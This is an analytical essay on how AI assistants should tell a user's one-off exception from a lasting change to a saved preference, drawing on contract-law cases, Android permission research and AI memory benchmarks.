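The UK Supreme Court considered a similar clause in a dispute over office space in London. Rock Advertising had a twelve-month licence from MWB that required both sides to sign any variation. By February 2012, Rock Advertising owed more than £12,000. Its director proposed a new payment schedule to an MWB credit controller by phone, and the trial judge found that she agreed to it, though she denied this. Her boss rejected the schedule, and MWB locked Rock Advertising out. The outcome depended on whether the phone agreement had changed the contract.

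All five judges said it hadn't. Lord Sumption wrote for four of them in *Rock Advertising Limited v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited* (2018). He first had to answer a well-known argument by the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who held in 1919 that people who make a contract can unmake it, and that a clause forbidding change "may be changed like any other". On that reasoning, parties who agree to a change by phone also agree to drop the clause.

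Sumption replied that this overrides what the parties intended. People who sign a contract accept limits on what they can do later, and he saw no reason why they couldn't also limit how they change it. The clause makes spoken variations invalid rather than forbidding them, so agreeing one by phone isn't evidence that the parties meant to abandon the clause. The natural inference is that "they overlooked it". He pointed to the Vienna Convention on international sales, which lets parties make contracts informally but still enforces clauses of this kind.

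He also listed reasons why businesses want them. They make it harder to undermine a written agreement by claiming it was changed in conversation, prevent disputes about the exact terms of a change, and help companies control which employees can agree to changes. If one side has acted on a spoken change, the court may still protect that side through estoppel, the doctrine that stops people from going back on what they led others to believe. But estoppel requires words or conduct that clearly indicate the change is valid despite its informality, and something more than the spoken promise itself.

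Lord Briggs agreed with the result for a narrower reason. He thought the parties could agree orally to abandon the clause, since they had imposed it on themselves. But they had to do so expressly, unless the circumstances made it strictly necessary to infer that they had, as when a change calls for different performance before anyone could write it down. Agreeing to a new payment schedule without mentioning the clause wasn't enough.

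### "From now on I eat poultry", said in chat

Suppose the profile includes a rule that only edits can change it, and the user then writes "from now on I eat poultry" in a conversation. The judges' reasoning suggests different answers:

| Reasoning | What the message would do |
|---|---|
| Cardozo | Change the profile, since the newer statement also sets aside the rule about edits |
| Posner | Have no effect until someone acts on it, for example by buying chicken |
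| Easterbrook | Allow poultry until the user asks for the old rule again |
| Sumption | Leave the profile unchanged |
| Briggs | Leave the profile unchanged, unless the user also says to change it without an edit |

A deliberate-edit rule would be more generous than Sumption's reasoning, because the assistant would still follow the message for the rest of the conversation. The old entry would apply again in the next conversation.

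This hardly seems to respect a user who has said exactly what they want and for how long. Sumption's argument from autonomy depends on the parties having agreed to the clause, and most users never agreed that only edits would count. A software company decided that for them, perhaps without telling them. The Code requires a separate signature for much the same situation, where one side writes the form and the other hardly reads it.

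Briggs accepted that either side of a contract can insist on the clause for as long as it wants. But if a user no longer wants the rule about edits, nobody else is entitled to insist on it, so Cardozo's argument is stronger here than for contracts.

The case is different if the user chose the restriction. Someone who writes "Only change this entry when I edit it here" has decided in advance how the entry can change, perhaps because they know they give in easily at dinner time. Changing it because of a later remark would override a choice the user made carefully. Briggs's test is a sensible compromise for this user. Under it, "From now on I eat poultry" would not change the entry, but "Change my entry, I know I said only by editing" would be explicit enough to do so.

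Briggs's exception for urgent changes also fits tonight's dinner. The user wants to cook now, which is a reason to give them the recipe before they edit the profile, but the rule for next month can wait.

### Settings pages, saved memories and "only this time"

Current products separate lasting settings from passing requests, but not as strictly as this view requires. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's custom instructions as direct guidance from the user, whereas memory can develop across conversations. Users can correct the memory summary on a settings page, edit individual saved memories where available, or tell ChatGPT in conversation that something is out of date. In a guide, OpenAI also suggests saying "Remember that…" or "Forget that", and advises against saving one-off details.

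As a result, the effect of "from now on I eat poultry" can depend on where the old entry is stored. ChatGPT may update a saved memory, but only the user can change the custom instructions. Few users are likely to remember a year later which of the two they used.

Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a similar mixture for Claude. Users can read, edit and delete what Claude remembers under a list of topics in the settings. They can also tell Claude in a chat to remember, change or forget something, and the update applies from the next conversation. Claude also saves information on its own. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who mentions that a deadline has moved to September. Claude takes this into account in the next conversation without being asked to remember it.

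Claude is stricter with sensitive topics, such as health and religious beliefs, which it doesn't store unless the user turns on a setting. After that, a notice appears whenever Claude saves something sensitive, so that the user can review it. A diet followed for religious reasons would presumably count as sensitive, though one based on concern for animals might not.

An edit leaves a useful record only if the software keeps the earlier version. OpenAI says the controls for saved memories can include version history, depending on the plan and platform. Anthropic says the audit log for organisations that use Claude doesn't include individual members' memory edits. Without the earlier version, a user who deletes the entry about meat and regrets it would have to rewrite it from memory, including the reason.

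Some products also have a formal way to make an exception. ChatGPT's temporary chats never create or update memories, and before starting one the user can choose whether it draws on existing memories and custom instructions. A vegetarian who asks for roast chicken there can be confident that the request won't affect later suggestions. But if the user chooses not to draw on memories and instructions, ChatGPT also won't see a nut allergy recorded in them. OpenAI notes that saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular one, which memory may use.

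Phone permission prompts deal with duration more directly. Android shows one when an app needs access to something sensitive, such as the user's location. Google's *Request runtime permissions* tells developers to ask when the user starts using the feature that needs the access, so that the reason is clear. Android Central's *Android 11 features we love* describes the "Only this time" option that Android 11 added to prompts for location, the camera and the microphone. The permission ends when the user closes the app, so "this time" covers a whole session, much as an exception for roast chicken should cover the whole meal.

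An assistant could put the same choice under a recipe, with buttons labeled "Only this time" and "Always". The answer would be deliberate, and the user wouldn't have to find a settings page.

### When a first answer became permanent

Android 6.0, which came before the "Only this time" option, asked for a permission the first time an app needed it and applied the answer to all later requests of the same kind from that app. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) tested how well those first answers predicted what people wanted later.

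The researchers installed a modified version of Android on participants' phones in February and March 2016. About once a day, participants saw a prompt asking whether they would have allowed an app's recent access to data, such as their location or text messages. Their answers had no effect on the app. The analysis covered 4,224 answers from 131 people who took part for at least 20 days. The researchers then simulated different policies by treating each person's first answer as permanent and comparing it with their later answers.

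Participants fell into two groups. About 47% refused between 10% and 90% of the requests, and their answers depended on the circumstances, such as whether they could see that the app was running. The other 53% allowed or refused nearly everything. The table gives median accuracy:

| Policy | People who decided by context | People who nearly always gave one answer | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything after installation | 44.1% | 6.0% | 25.0% |
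| Keep the first answer for each app and type of data | 64.5% | 93.3% | 84.6% |
| Keep separate first answers for visible and hidden apps | 64.3% | 92.9% | 83.3% |

Android 6.0 used the policy in the middle row. It was wrong about 15% of the time overall, but more than a third of the time for people who decided by context. Keeping separate answers for visible and hidden apps didn't help, and it increased the average number of prompts from about 12 to 16.

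Wijesekera and colleagues considered their accuracy estimates an upper bound, because real phones also prompted users about requests that revealed nothing sensitive and then applied those answers to requests that did. But participants knew their answers had no consequences, so carelessness may explain some of the inconsistency. The phones and permission rules have changed since, and the percentages are not evidence about diets.

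The study supports one premise of the deliberate-edit view, that an answer about a particular occasion can make a poor rule. But participants never wrote their own rules, so the results don't show that a deliberate rule would have predicted their choices better. For participants who decided by context, even a carefully chosen "always" or "never" would often have been wrong. A model that learned from several answers and their circumstances did better, reaching a median accuracy of 96.8% after 12 prompts.

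### People who expect speech to work

The obvious problem with this view is that people forget about formal channels. In *Rock Advertising*, Briggs thought that probably neither the director nor the credit controller had known about the clause, and remarked that employees often agree changes "blissfully unaware" of such a clause in the small print. Wijesekera and colleagues made the similar point that many phone users are unlikely to configure complicated control panels.

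Users of an assistant have even less reason to think of a settings page. They make every other request by typing or speaking, and they have seen this work in products that update memory from conversation. If someone says "from now on I eat poultry" and the assistant is still suggesting only vegetarian meals a week later, they will conclude that it wasn't listening. Sumption had little sympathy for parties who remember a clause and ignore it, but his reasoning was about businesses that had signed a contract, and it would be harsh to apply it to people using an assistant to plan meals.

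A defender can reply that the assistant should offer to make the edit. After "from now on I eat poultry", it could provide the recipe and ask, "Shall I change your entry to 'I don't eat meat except poultry, for ethical reasons; never suggest other meat dishes'?" The user could save the new wording with one tap, and the entry would stay unchanged if they ignored the offer. The assistant should also show the old text so that the user notices if the new version has lost something.

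This reply answers most of the objection, but it requires the assistant to recognise when the user might want a lasting change, which is the kind of interpretation the view was meant to avoid. The assistant's judgment can be less accurate here, however, because wrongly suspecting a lasting change leads only to an unnecessary question. Missing one is more serious, since the assistant doesn't offer an edit and the old entry stays.

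Offering edits too often would also defeat their purpose. Wijesekera and colleagues warn that people who see frequent prompts may pay less attention to later, more serious ones. If the assistant offered an edit with every chicken recipe, users would soon tap "yes" without reading, and the edits would no longer be deliberate. It makes more sense to offer an edit when the user's wording suggests a lasting change, and to accept a refusal. Google similarly advises app developers that persistent nagging doesn't respect the user's choice.

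A voice assistant may have no screen, so it could read the new entry aloud and wait for a "yes". This still gives the user a chance to think about the rule and leaves a record of the agreed wording. Requiring a settings page as well would mainly protect the profile from other people in a shared house, which is a reasonable concern, particularly for a setting such as a spending limit.

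## The view that repeated exceptions add up to a change

On this view, the assistant treats the first request for roast chicken as an exception and doesn't change the entry about meat, but it remembers the request. If the user asks for chicken again on Thursday and for turkey the following week, the assistant becomes more confident that they now eat poultry. At some point it acts on that belief, even if the user has never written "from now on".

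The strongest argument for this view is that some people change their habits gradually, without a decision they could announce. A vegetarian might drift into eating poultry one dinner at a time, and an assistant that waits for a marker or an edit would keep suggesting vegetarian meals indefinitely. The change would still show in the person's requests. A dinner guest, a craving or a recipe for a neighbour could easily explain one request for chicken, but none of these is likely to explain twelve in three weeks.

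### Course of performance

American sales law gives conduct a similar role. Section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code, as it appears in the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014), keeps section 2-208's rule on repeated performance and calls such conduct a course of performance. The rule still requires that one party have repeated occasions to perform, and that the other party know of the performance, have a chance to object, and either accept it or stay silent.

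If the restaurant's plates arrive on the 8th three months in a row and the manager unpacks them without comment, all four conditions hold. The condition about knowledge fails if the manager never learns when the plates arrived.

One late delivery can't be a course of performance, because the definition requires a sequence of acts. The drafters' old comment said that a single act isn't enough, but the current comments, reproduced in LegalFix's *Course of performance, course of dealing, and usage of trade* (2019), omit that statement. Beyond requiring more than one act, the law sets no minimum number. According to the opinion on Justia, Shell's two price concessions to Nanakuli were enough, partly because those were the only two occasions before the dispute that called for a concession. Two late deliveries out of ten would be much weaker evidence than two out of two.

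Express terms normally prevail over conduct that contradicts them, but under subsection (f), and subject to section 2-209, a course of performance is "relevant to show a waiver ..." of a term it contradicts. Three deliveries on the 8th don't change the meaning of "the 1st", but they may be evidence that the restaurant has stopped insisting on the 1st, or that both sides have agreed to a new date.

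A New York appeals court had to decide when such tolerance begins to cover the future. The Commercial Division Blog's *Parties' Course of Conduct Trumps No-Oral-Waiver Clause* (2017) quotes its decision at length. Kamco and related buyers had agreed to buy minimum amounts of a product called Trakloc every month and every year. They fell short in 2005 and again in 2006, while two suppliers carried on with the contracts. The court treated the suppliers' conduct differently as time went on:

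- By continuing after 2005, the suppliers gave up the right to end the contracts over that year's shortfall, but not their rights for 2006.
- By accepting the shortfalls of early 2006, they waived each monthly minimum as it fell due, but not the later ones.
- After more months without a formal protest, their conduct reached a "tipping point" and waived the remaining minimums for 2006 as well.

The court didn't say exactly when the tipping point came, because it was clearly before the suppliers first tried to enforce their rights that November or December. By July, one supplier had conceded that the buyers had no realistic chance of meeting the annual minimum and had agreed that Kamco could return almost $48,000 worth of goods.

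The same kind of conduct therefore counted as a series of exceptions for months before it affected the future. Even then, the court found only a waiver, which in a profile would be closer to an open-ended suspension than to an amendment.

If a user has forgotten their saved rule about meat, even ten requests for chicken recipes show only what they eat, not whether they would give up the rule. The assistant could mention the rule with each recipe, but the user's silence would then be ambiguous, because someone who reads "I've kept your rule about meat" ten times without objecting has accepted the rule as well as the recipes.

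### Clauses that stop conduct from counting

Many contracts include an anti-waiver clause, which lets a party overlook a breach without losing its rights. Benesch's *Course of Performance as Contract Amendment or Waiver* (2026), a law firm's guide, shows that these clauses protect less than people expect. In a Delaware case, a tenant had paid rent late and defaulted in other ways during a fifteen-year lease. The landlord let the tenant renew for five years without objecting, then refused a further renewal because of the old defaults. The state's supreme court held that the clause preserved the landlord's right to insist on strict performance in future, but didn't let the landlord act on defaults it had overlooked for years.

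A party can also waive the anti-waiver clause itself. In 2025 another Delaware court held that the members of a company had waited so long to demand a colleague's contribution that they had waived both the breach and the clause. In *Kamco*, the court stopped the suppliers from relying on a clause against oral waivers because they had accepted the shortfalls for so long. Courts have been more willing to enforce clauses that deal with conduct directly. A federal court in New York enforced one under which no course of performance could explain or modify any term. Benesch also suggests naming the conduct, for example by stating that accepting a late delivery doesn't change the delivery date.

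A user could add a similar sentence to the profile, such as "If I ask for meat, that doesn't change this rule, however often I do it." The user could still amend the entry by saying "from now on I eat poultry", which wouldn't work under a rule that only edits to the profile count. The sentence also deserves more respect than an anti-waiver clause in a contract, because there is no other party to protect.

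### How quickly the evidence builds up

A simple calculation shows how a pattern of requests can be convincing evidence of a change when a single request isn't. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the user's value has changed before the assistant sees any requests. Suppose also that a user whose value hasn't changed asks for meat in 10% of dinner requests, while a user whose value has changed does so in 60%. These illustrative figures are separate from those in the earlier example about silence.

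The odds that the user's values have changed start at 1 to 9. A request for meat is six times as likely from a user who has changed as from one who hasn't (0.60 ÷ 0.10), so it multiplies the odds by 6. A meatless request is only 4/9 as likely (0.40 ÷ 0.90), so it multiplies the odds by 4/9.

| Dinner requests so far | Calculation | Odds of a change | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting point | 1 to 9 | 0.10 |
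| Meat | 1/9 × 6 | 2 to 3 | 0.40 |
| Meat, then meat | 2/3 × 6 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| Meat, then meatless | 2/3 × 4/9 | 8 to 27 | about 0.23 |

After one request for chicken, the user probably still holds the value. A second chicken request in a row makes it more likely than not that the value has changed, whereas a request for a lentil recipe brings the probability of a change most of the way back to where it started. How high that probability should be before the assistant amends the profile depends on how bad it would be to amend it wrongly and how bad it would be to leave it out of date.

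The meatless requests matter as much as the meat ones. With these figures, the evidence for a change grows over time only if meat makes up more than about 31% of dinner requests. A user who asks for ten dinners a month, one of them chicken, will have made twelve exceptions after a year. That is the number expected from someone whose value hasn't changed, so an assistant that counted only the exceptions would wrongly conclude that the value had changed.

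An overall share can also hide a pattern. Suppose the user asks for a dinner every day and wants chicken every Sunday. Only one request in seven is for meat, so by that calculation nothing has changed. But the regular Sunday requests suggest a standing exception for that day.

The calculation also treats each request as separate evidence, which is often unrealistic. A week with an aunt who cooks chicken could explain several requests. Suppose there is a 0.05 chance that the user is on such a visit, during which they also ask for meat 60% of the time, and the chance that nothing has changed drops from 0.90 to 0.85. After two meat requests in a row, the probability that the value has changed is then only 0.58, and the probability of a visit is 0.29. More requests during the same week can't separate the two explanations, because the user would ask for meat equally often under both. The assistant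 has to see what the user asks for after the visit.

### Records that keep the question open

To recognise a pattern, the software has to keep the early requests without acting on them too soon. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that can do this. A small language model, called the writer, reads the user's past messages and the current request. It then produces a list of records for a larger model, the agent, which answers the user. Each record has four fields: a claim about the user, the evidence for it, the scope in which it applies, and a status. The status marks the claim as active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted by the user.

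After two requests for chicken, the records might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never suggest meat dishes, for ethical reasons | Profile entry | Always | Active |
| Wants roast chicken | Monday's message | Monday's dinner | Active |
| Wants chicken curry | Thursday's message | Thursday's dinner | Active |

On Friday, only the first record applies, so the agent should suggest something meatless. In one of the researchers' examples, the writer similarly keeps a one-off instruction about oat milk but doesn't pass it to the agent for a later dinner order.

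The system also keeps the original messages, and the writer rewrites its records from scratch whenever the history or the request changes, so it can always revise its interpretation of Monday's message. If the user asks for chicken a third time, the writer could produce a new record, "now cooks chicken regularly", and cite all three messages as evidence.

Lu and colleagues explain the design with a formula much like the calculation above, plus a term for the chance that preferences change between interactions. But the system doesn't compute any probabilities. The writer can list three messages as evidence, but no rule determines how much they prove. The writer also may not receive every message, because long histories don't fit into its input. In one of the study's two benchmarks, the system kept only the beginning of each history, so it could miss a later change of diet.

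That benchmark, PersonaMem-v2, has 5,000 test questions, some of which involve preferences that have changed. With Qwen3.5-397B-A17B as the agent, HabitusMem answered 53.7% correctly, compared with 48.9% for the next-best memory system and 56.9% when the agent received the history directly. Removing the evidence, scope and status fields lowered accuracy only slightly, to 52.4%. Training the writer to update old records with new evidence also made little difference. Without that training, accuracy rose to 54.4% with Qwen and fell from 48.4% to 47.3% with another agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

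A smaller test suggests that good records may not be enough. The researchers wrote ten short histories for each of several conditions and checked both the records and the answers. When a newer preference replaced an old one, each agent answered nine of the ten questions correctly. When the user withdrew a preference, the writer marked it as retracted every time, yet Qwen answered only one question correctly and DeepSeek two. When a preference applied only with a partner and the question was about an occasion when the user was alone, DeepSeek answered two of ten correctly and Qwen answered all ten. An agent with DeepSeek's weakness could read "Monday's dinner" and still suggest chicken on Friday. None of these tests varied how many times the user departed from a preference, so they don't show whether the system can tell three exceptions from a change.

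### Thresholds for passing and lasting interests

*PersonaMem-v3* does set numbers for how much evidence is enough. The researchers built its 200 simulated users from anonymised social media activity, with over 4,000 events per user over 30 days. A language model proposed preferences that might explain an event, and the software looked for other events that supported each preference. An explicit action, such as a like or a save, counted for one point, and an implicit one, such as watching most of a video, counted for half a point.

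A short-term interest needed a score of 3, while a long-term preference needed 20 if the evidence was explicit and 50 if it was implicit. The researchers treated isolated contradictions as noise and repeated ones as a possible change. They also let an interest end when the situation behind it, such as a trip or a purchase, was over.

By these standards, three chicken recipes in a week would show that the user wants chicken at the moment, and it would take twenty to show a lasting preference. These numbers don't suit a meal planner, because the researchers chose them for people who produced more than 130 events a day. Someone who cooks chicken twice a week would need ten weeks to reach twenty. But requiring less evidence for a passing interest than for a lasting one is sensible. The assistant could allow chicken for the rest of the week after a few requests and leave the entry unchanged until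 the pattern had outlasted any likely visit.

The benchmark tests whether models stop using such interests once they expire. In one task, a model ranks social media posts before and after a short-term interest expires, and should use the interest only while it lasts. In another, the model answers ordinary questions after a preference has changed or expired. Current agents solve only a limited part of the full benchmark, and adding a memory system made some models personalise too much and others less so.

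However, these tests can't show that the thresholds are right, because the researchers used those thresholds to decide which preferences each simulated user had. A model can do well by reaching the same conclusions as the software. To find out whether twenty events indicate a lasting preference, someone would have to ask the people concerned.

### Values that outlast the lapses

The main objection is that a stated value may express what a user is trying to do rather than what the user already does. A user can believe that eating meat is wrong, eat chicken twice a week and be unhappy about it. The chicken dinners contradict "I don't eat meat" but not the ethical reason behind it, and they may make the instruction "never suggest meat dishes" more important. Users who find meat hard to resist have the most need for an assistant that doesn't bring it up, and they would lose that help if the assistant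 dropped the rule after enough lapses.

The calculation has the same weakness, because it assumes that users whose value stands rarely ask for meat. If this user finds the rule difficult and asks for meat 40% of the time while still believing in it, each request multiplies the odds of a change by only 1.5 (0.60 ÷ 0.40). Two requests in a row then give a probability of 0.20 instead of 0.80, and it takes nine to pass 0.80. If the user asks for meat as often as someone who has given up the rule, the assistant can't tell from any number of requests whether the value has changed. An assistant rarely knows which kind of user it has, and the entry about meat doesn't record how hard the user finds the rule to keep.

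Courts have less reason to worry about this, because the restaurant's private regret about accepting late plates hardly matters if the seller has reasonably relied on its conduct. But whether a user's profile should change depends entirely on what the user privately wants.

An assistant could also create the pattern itself. If a user asks for chicken twice and then accepts the assistant's suggestion of a chicken curry, the assistant might count the curry as a third piece of evidence for dropping the user's rule, even if the user was tired and would never have thought of chicken that evening. The assistant should therefore give little weight to meals it suggested, at least for settings that limit what it may suggest.

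### Proposing the change

A defender can accept all of this and still treat the pattern as a reason to ask. After the fourth chicken recipe in two weeks, the assistant could write, "You've been cooking a lot of chicken lately. Should I start suggesting poultry, or keep your rule as it is?" A user who has drifted into eating poultry can then say so without having to remember the profile, and one who is struggling with the rule can keep it. If the probability that the value has changed is 0.80, one user in five still holds the old value. Changing the rule without asking would be wrong for those users, whereas an unnecessary question takes a few seconds to answer.

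The pattern also helps the assistant ask about the right change. If every request was for poultry, it should propose allowing poultry and leave the ban on beef and pork in place. If they all came on Sundays, it should propose a standing exception for Sundays. The assistant could use HabitusMem's evidence field to show the user which requests prompted the question.

If the user answers "Keep it, I'm trying to stop", the assistant should save that answer with the entry. The saved answer serves the same purpose as the written objections that Benesch advises companies to send after each breach, which make it harder to argue later that the company had stopped caring about the term. The four chicken recipes are no longer evidence that the user has abandoned the rule, and further lapses should count for much less because the user has explained them in advance. Otherwise the assistant would ask again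 after the next chicken dinner, and the user would have to keep defending the decision to give up meat.

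## Whether assistants can tell exceptions from amendments and act on the difference

An assistant needs three abilities to follow any of the four views. It has to work out how long a request should apply and what it covers. It has to depart from a setting when the user asks or when the setting doesn't fit the situation. Afterwards, it has to restore the setting, or use the new version if the user has amended it.

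An assistant can have one of these abilities and lack the others. It might understand that "just this once" covers a single dinner and still suggest chicken the next day. Another assistant might go back to lentils after every exception only because it never takes in any change. It would seem able to restore the user's settings until the user wrote "from now on I eat poultry" and it kept suggesting lentils.

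### Reading the scope

The control arm of *Remembered as Brief* incidentally tests whether models apply a request too broadly. A user asked for a two-line summary of a news article. The software then prompted the model to save, for future conversations, any lasting facts about the user and their preferences, or to reply "NONE" if nothing was worth saving. The user's request applied only to that article, but GLM-5.3 Flash saved a preference for brevity in 45% of these episodes.

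The paper gives no control figure for the other four models. The 45% also seems to come from a search for words such as "short" and "brief", so it may include some notes that correctly described a single request. The notes did little harm later, since GLM left out a critical point in 11% of its answers to unrelated questions, compared with 9% when its memory held only facts about the user.

In another arm, the user mentioned during an unrelated chat, such as one about a dinner menu or a parking form, that they get anxious and are hopeless with numbers and forms. Three models recorded this in their notes in every episode, while GPT-6 Luna did so in 99% of episodes and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 78%. Without the remark, such notes appeared in at most 5% of episodes. One of GPT-6 Luna's notes described a user who "gets anxious easily" and recommended gentle, reassuring language.

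These notes may not be mistakes, since the user spoke in the simple present, which suggests a lasting trait. Any mistake lies in applying the trait too widely, because someone who dreads parking forms may still want every detail about a medicine. Four of the five models omitted critical points more often after the remark than with facts alone, by 5 to 14 percentage points, but part of that increase came from having any earlier chat in memory. Compared with the same chat without the remark, only DeepSeek V4 Pro showed a clear increase, of 8 points.

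The user did not contradict an earlier setting in either arm. The results show that an assistant given a general invitation to save notes can treat a passing request as a lasting preference. TellOnce's success with one-task instructions suggests that more specific instructions may help.

### Departing when a setting doesn't fit

Suppose the user asks what to cook on Saturday. The rule about meat should guide the answer if they are eating alone, but perhaps not if they have promised a neighbour chicken soup. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) built 1,227 pairs of situations like these. The two situations in a pair share a stored preference and a request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. The preferences covered food, films, activities and other everyday subjects, and the situations differed in details such as time, money and company.

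The researchers gave eight models two tests. In one, the model chose among four prepared replies. In the other, it wrote its own reply, and a separate model judged whether that reply used the preference and suited the situation. A model succeeded on a pair of situations only if it responded appropriately in both.

| Model | Chose well in both situations | Wrote appropriate answers in both | Used the preference in both written answers |
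|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

The two tests use different scoring rules, so the percentages for choosing and writing aren't directly comparable. However, among pairs where a model had chosen well both times, it used the preference in both written answers at least 71.8% of the time. Recognising a suitable reply therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will write one.

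In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee is at a market with just enough credit for coffee from the self-serve urn. When choosing from given replies, Claude Opus 5 picked the one that recommended the urn. When it wrote its own answer, it followed the preference but ignored the user's situation, telling them to skip the urn and get coffee later at another shop.

PairPref tests non-application, not exceptions. The user never asks to set the preference aside, and the situations don't specify whether the assistant should follow it. A request for roast chicken by name is easier in this respect because it makes clear what the user wants for dinner tonight. The low scores for written answers are therefore more relevant to the neighbour's soup, and they don't show that models would refuse the chicken recipe or suggest tofu instead.

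The scoring was also strict. Lu and colleagues counted implicit reliance on a preference as using it, and they excluded any pair in which an answer hedged, for example by recommending one option for eating alone and another for company. That left between 1,011 and 1,153 pairs per model. Hedging can be sensible when a request is unclear, but here the conversation included the situation.

An assistant can't solve this problem just by selecting relevant memories. When a classifier saw only the preference and the request, it recommended using the preference for both cases in 99.4% of the pairs. The rule about meat is relevant to every question about dinner, including the neighbour's.

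A stricter prompt that distinguished whether a preference is true from whether it applies now helped somewhat. In the multiple-choice test, Claude Opus 5 chose the preference in the wrong situation 3.6% of the time, down from 11.5%. But seven of the eight models also chose it less often where it did apply. GPT-6 Astra's success with written answers rose from 17.9% to 26.8%, so most of its pairs still failed.

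*Remembered as Brief* tested a more promising method on settings that ask for short answers. A short answer can still include a safety warning. When a user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator out of the rain, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite kept the warning about distance from the house in a 23-word answer. But in all five models, adding "Prefers short, simple answers" to memory increased the share of answers that lacked a critical point, from 16% to 64% for Gemini and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna.

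The method has two stages. The model first lists what the user must know, using the question and the user's circumstances but not their preferences. It then writes a short answer that must include those points. In a harder version of the test, where the user also asked the model to keep it simple, the share of DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers that lacked a critical point fell from 47% to 19% with this method, but only to 31% with a one-line instruction never to omit important information. An assistant could plan dinner in a similar way, working out who will be eating before it consults the rule about meat.

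### Restoring the setting afterwards

The temporary-overwrite test by Zhao and colleagues comes closest to testing whether a model returns to the permanent value after an exception. The test labels each fact as permanent or temporary. The researchers ran 1,000 episodes with two small models. For each contested fact, the model ranked the permanent value against four temporary ones. The table shows the overwrite rate, which is the share of remembered facts for which the model later gave a temporary value.

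| Memory | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Three other methods | 39.0–42.3% | 38.3–39.7% |
| LifeFuse-Mem | 36.3% | 30.6% |
| LifeFuse-Mem, without training its router on the labels | 41.3% | 40.6% |

LifeFuse-Mem, the researchers' own system, reserves part of its memory for permanent information. A component called a router, trained on the labels, controls what can change that part. Without that training, most or all of the improvement disappeared. During the test, the system also used a copy of its memory from before the temporary values arrived.

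Even the improvement is difficult to interpret, because every method was about 20% accurate across all the questions about permanent values, roughly what guessing among five candidates would produce. A model that happened to favour the same candidate before and after the temporary values would count as having remembered it. The experiment shows that separate storage may reduce overwriting once something else has determined whether a value is temporary or permanent, but it isn't good evidence that current assistants can return to the permanent values after temporary ones.

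### Keeping up with amendments

The remaining studies test lasting changes, so the assistant should always follow the new setting afterwards. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) collected 1,446 constraints from real conversations, such as a request for snarky responses or a ban on pronouns, and used them in simulated conversations of 50 turns. Depending on the test, one constraint stayed in force throughout, new constraints replaced old ones, or new constraints were added to them. A separate model checked whether each answer satisfied every constraint in force.

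Each time a new constraint replaced the old one, the 11 models' average accuracy returned to its level at the start of the conversation. It then fell again, often faster than it had after the first constraint. In the running example, a model would follow "from now on I eat poultry" immediately but become less reliable over the following requests. The checks covered only the current constraint, so they don't show whether models, when they failed, went back to the old one or ignored both.

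Adding constraints was much harder. With a single constraint, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first and last turns. When the conversation began with one constraint and gained two more, it fell by 63%. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because three constraints are harder to satisfy than one. But once all three were in force, models did worse than when they had received all three at the start. This matters for standing exceptions such as "Chicken is fine at Sunday lunch", which require the assistant to remember an old rule and a later addition. A rewritten entry gives it both at once.

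When SEQUOR mixed additions and replacements of constraints, average accuracy fell by 27%, although the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost only 9%. The model that checked the answers had wrongly failed 11.5% of satisfactory answers in an earlier trial, so the scores may be somewhat too low. That probably doesn't explain the decline, since the checking model judged each answer separately. None of the constraints were temporary, so models never had to restore an earlier one.

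#### Changes of preference over months

Li and colleagues tested changes over a longer period in MemPABench. Each of the four simulated users had 99 sessions with the assistant over four simulated months and changed five preferences about its behaviour, each after something went wrong. They compared four memory systems. One of them, file memory, keeps a running text file that the model reads in full. The other three search a store for entries that resemble the user's latest message.

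| What the model had | Correct setting at the end | Correct before and after a change | Correct at work and in personal life, where the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6% | 11.2% | 21.8% |
| Search-based memory | 49.9–50.0% | 10.8–15.0% | 19.9–22.2% |
| File memory | 59.2% | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| The correct setting | about 99% | 98.3% | 99.5% |

Random choice would give 45.2% in the first column. The middle column is the best test of amendments, because a model that always behaves the same way can't be right both before and after a change. File memory more than doubled the score there, but models using it still failed to follow about three in four changes. Models almost always selected the correct setting when the researchers gave it to them, so the main difficulty was getting the right information to the model.

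The search-based systems often stored the relevant information but didn't retrieve it. In one case, all of them had stored a user's objection to an unprompted reminder, but none retrieved it when the model next had to decide whether to send another reminder. One of the systems retrieved the original reminder without the objection. In a larger sample, the search-based systems supplied a usable preference in 7 of 334 cases, while file memory did so in 60 of 111.

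With file memory, the model applied a work setting to personal life, or the reverse, in 26.9% of the cases where a user wanted the two treated differently. An assistant can therefore be right that a change should last and still apply it too widely. For example, it could treat "Chicken is fine at work lunches" as permission for chicken at home.

Assistants also sometimes knew the setting but didn't act on it. One model correctly chose to hide its reasoning, then added a section with three reasons for its answer. The preferences tested here were about the assistant's conduct and conflicted with strong habits in the models. Li and colleagues point to earlier work in which search-based memory handled most questions about content preferences correctly, so a change in the user's diet may be easier for an assistant to follow.

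#### When the old value comes up again

Even after recording a change, an assistant can return to the old value when the conversation mentions it. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Context Changes*, using dialogues where users had changed preferences about meals, music or learning. When the old preference came up again shortly before the question, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, gave the old value in 75.5% to 94.5% of answers. When an unrelated preference was updated just before the question instead, it did so in 16%.

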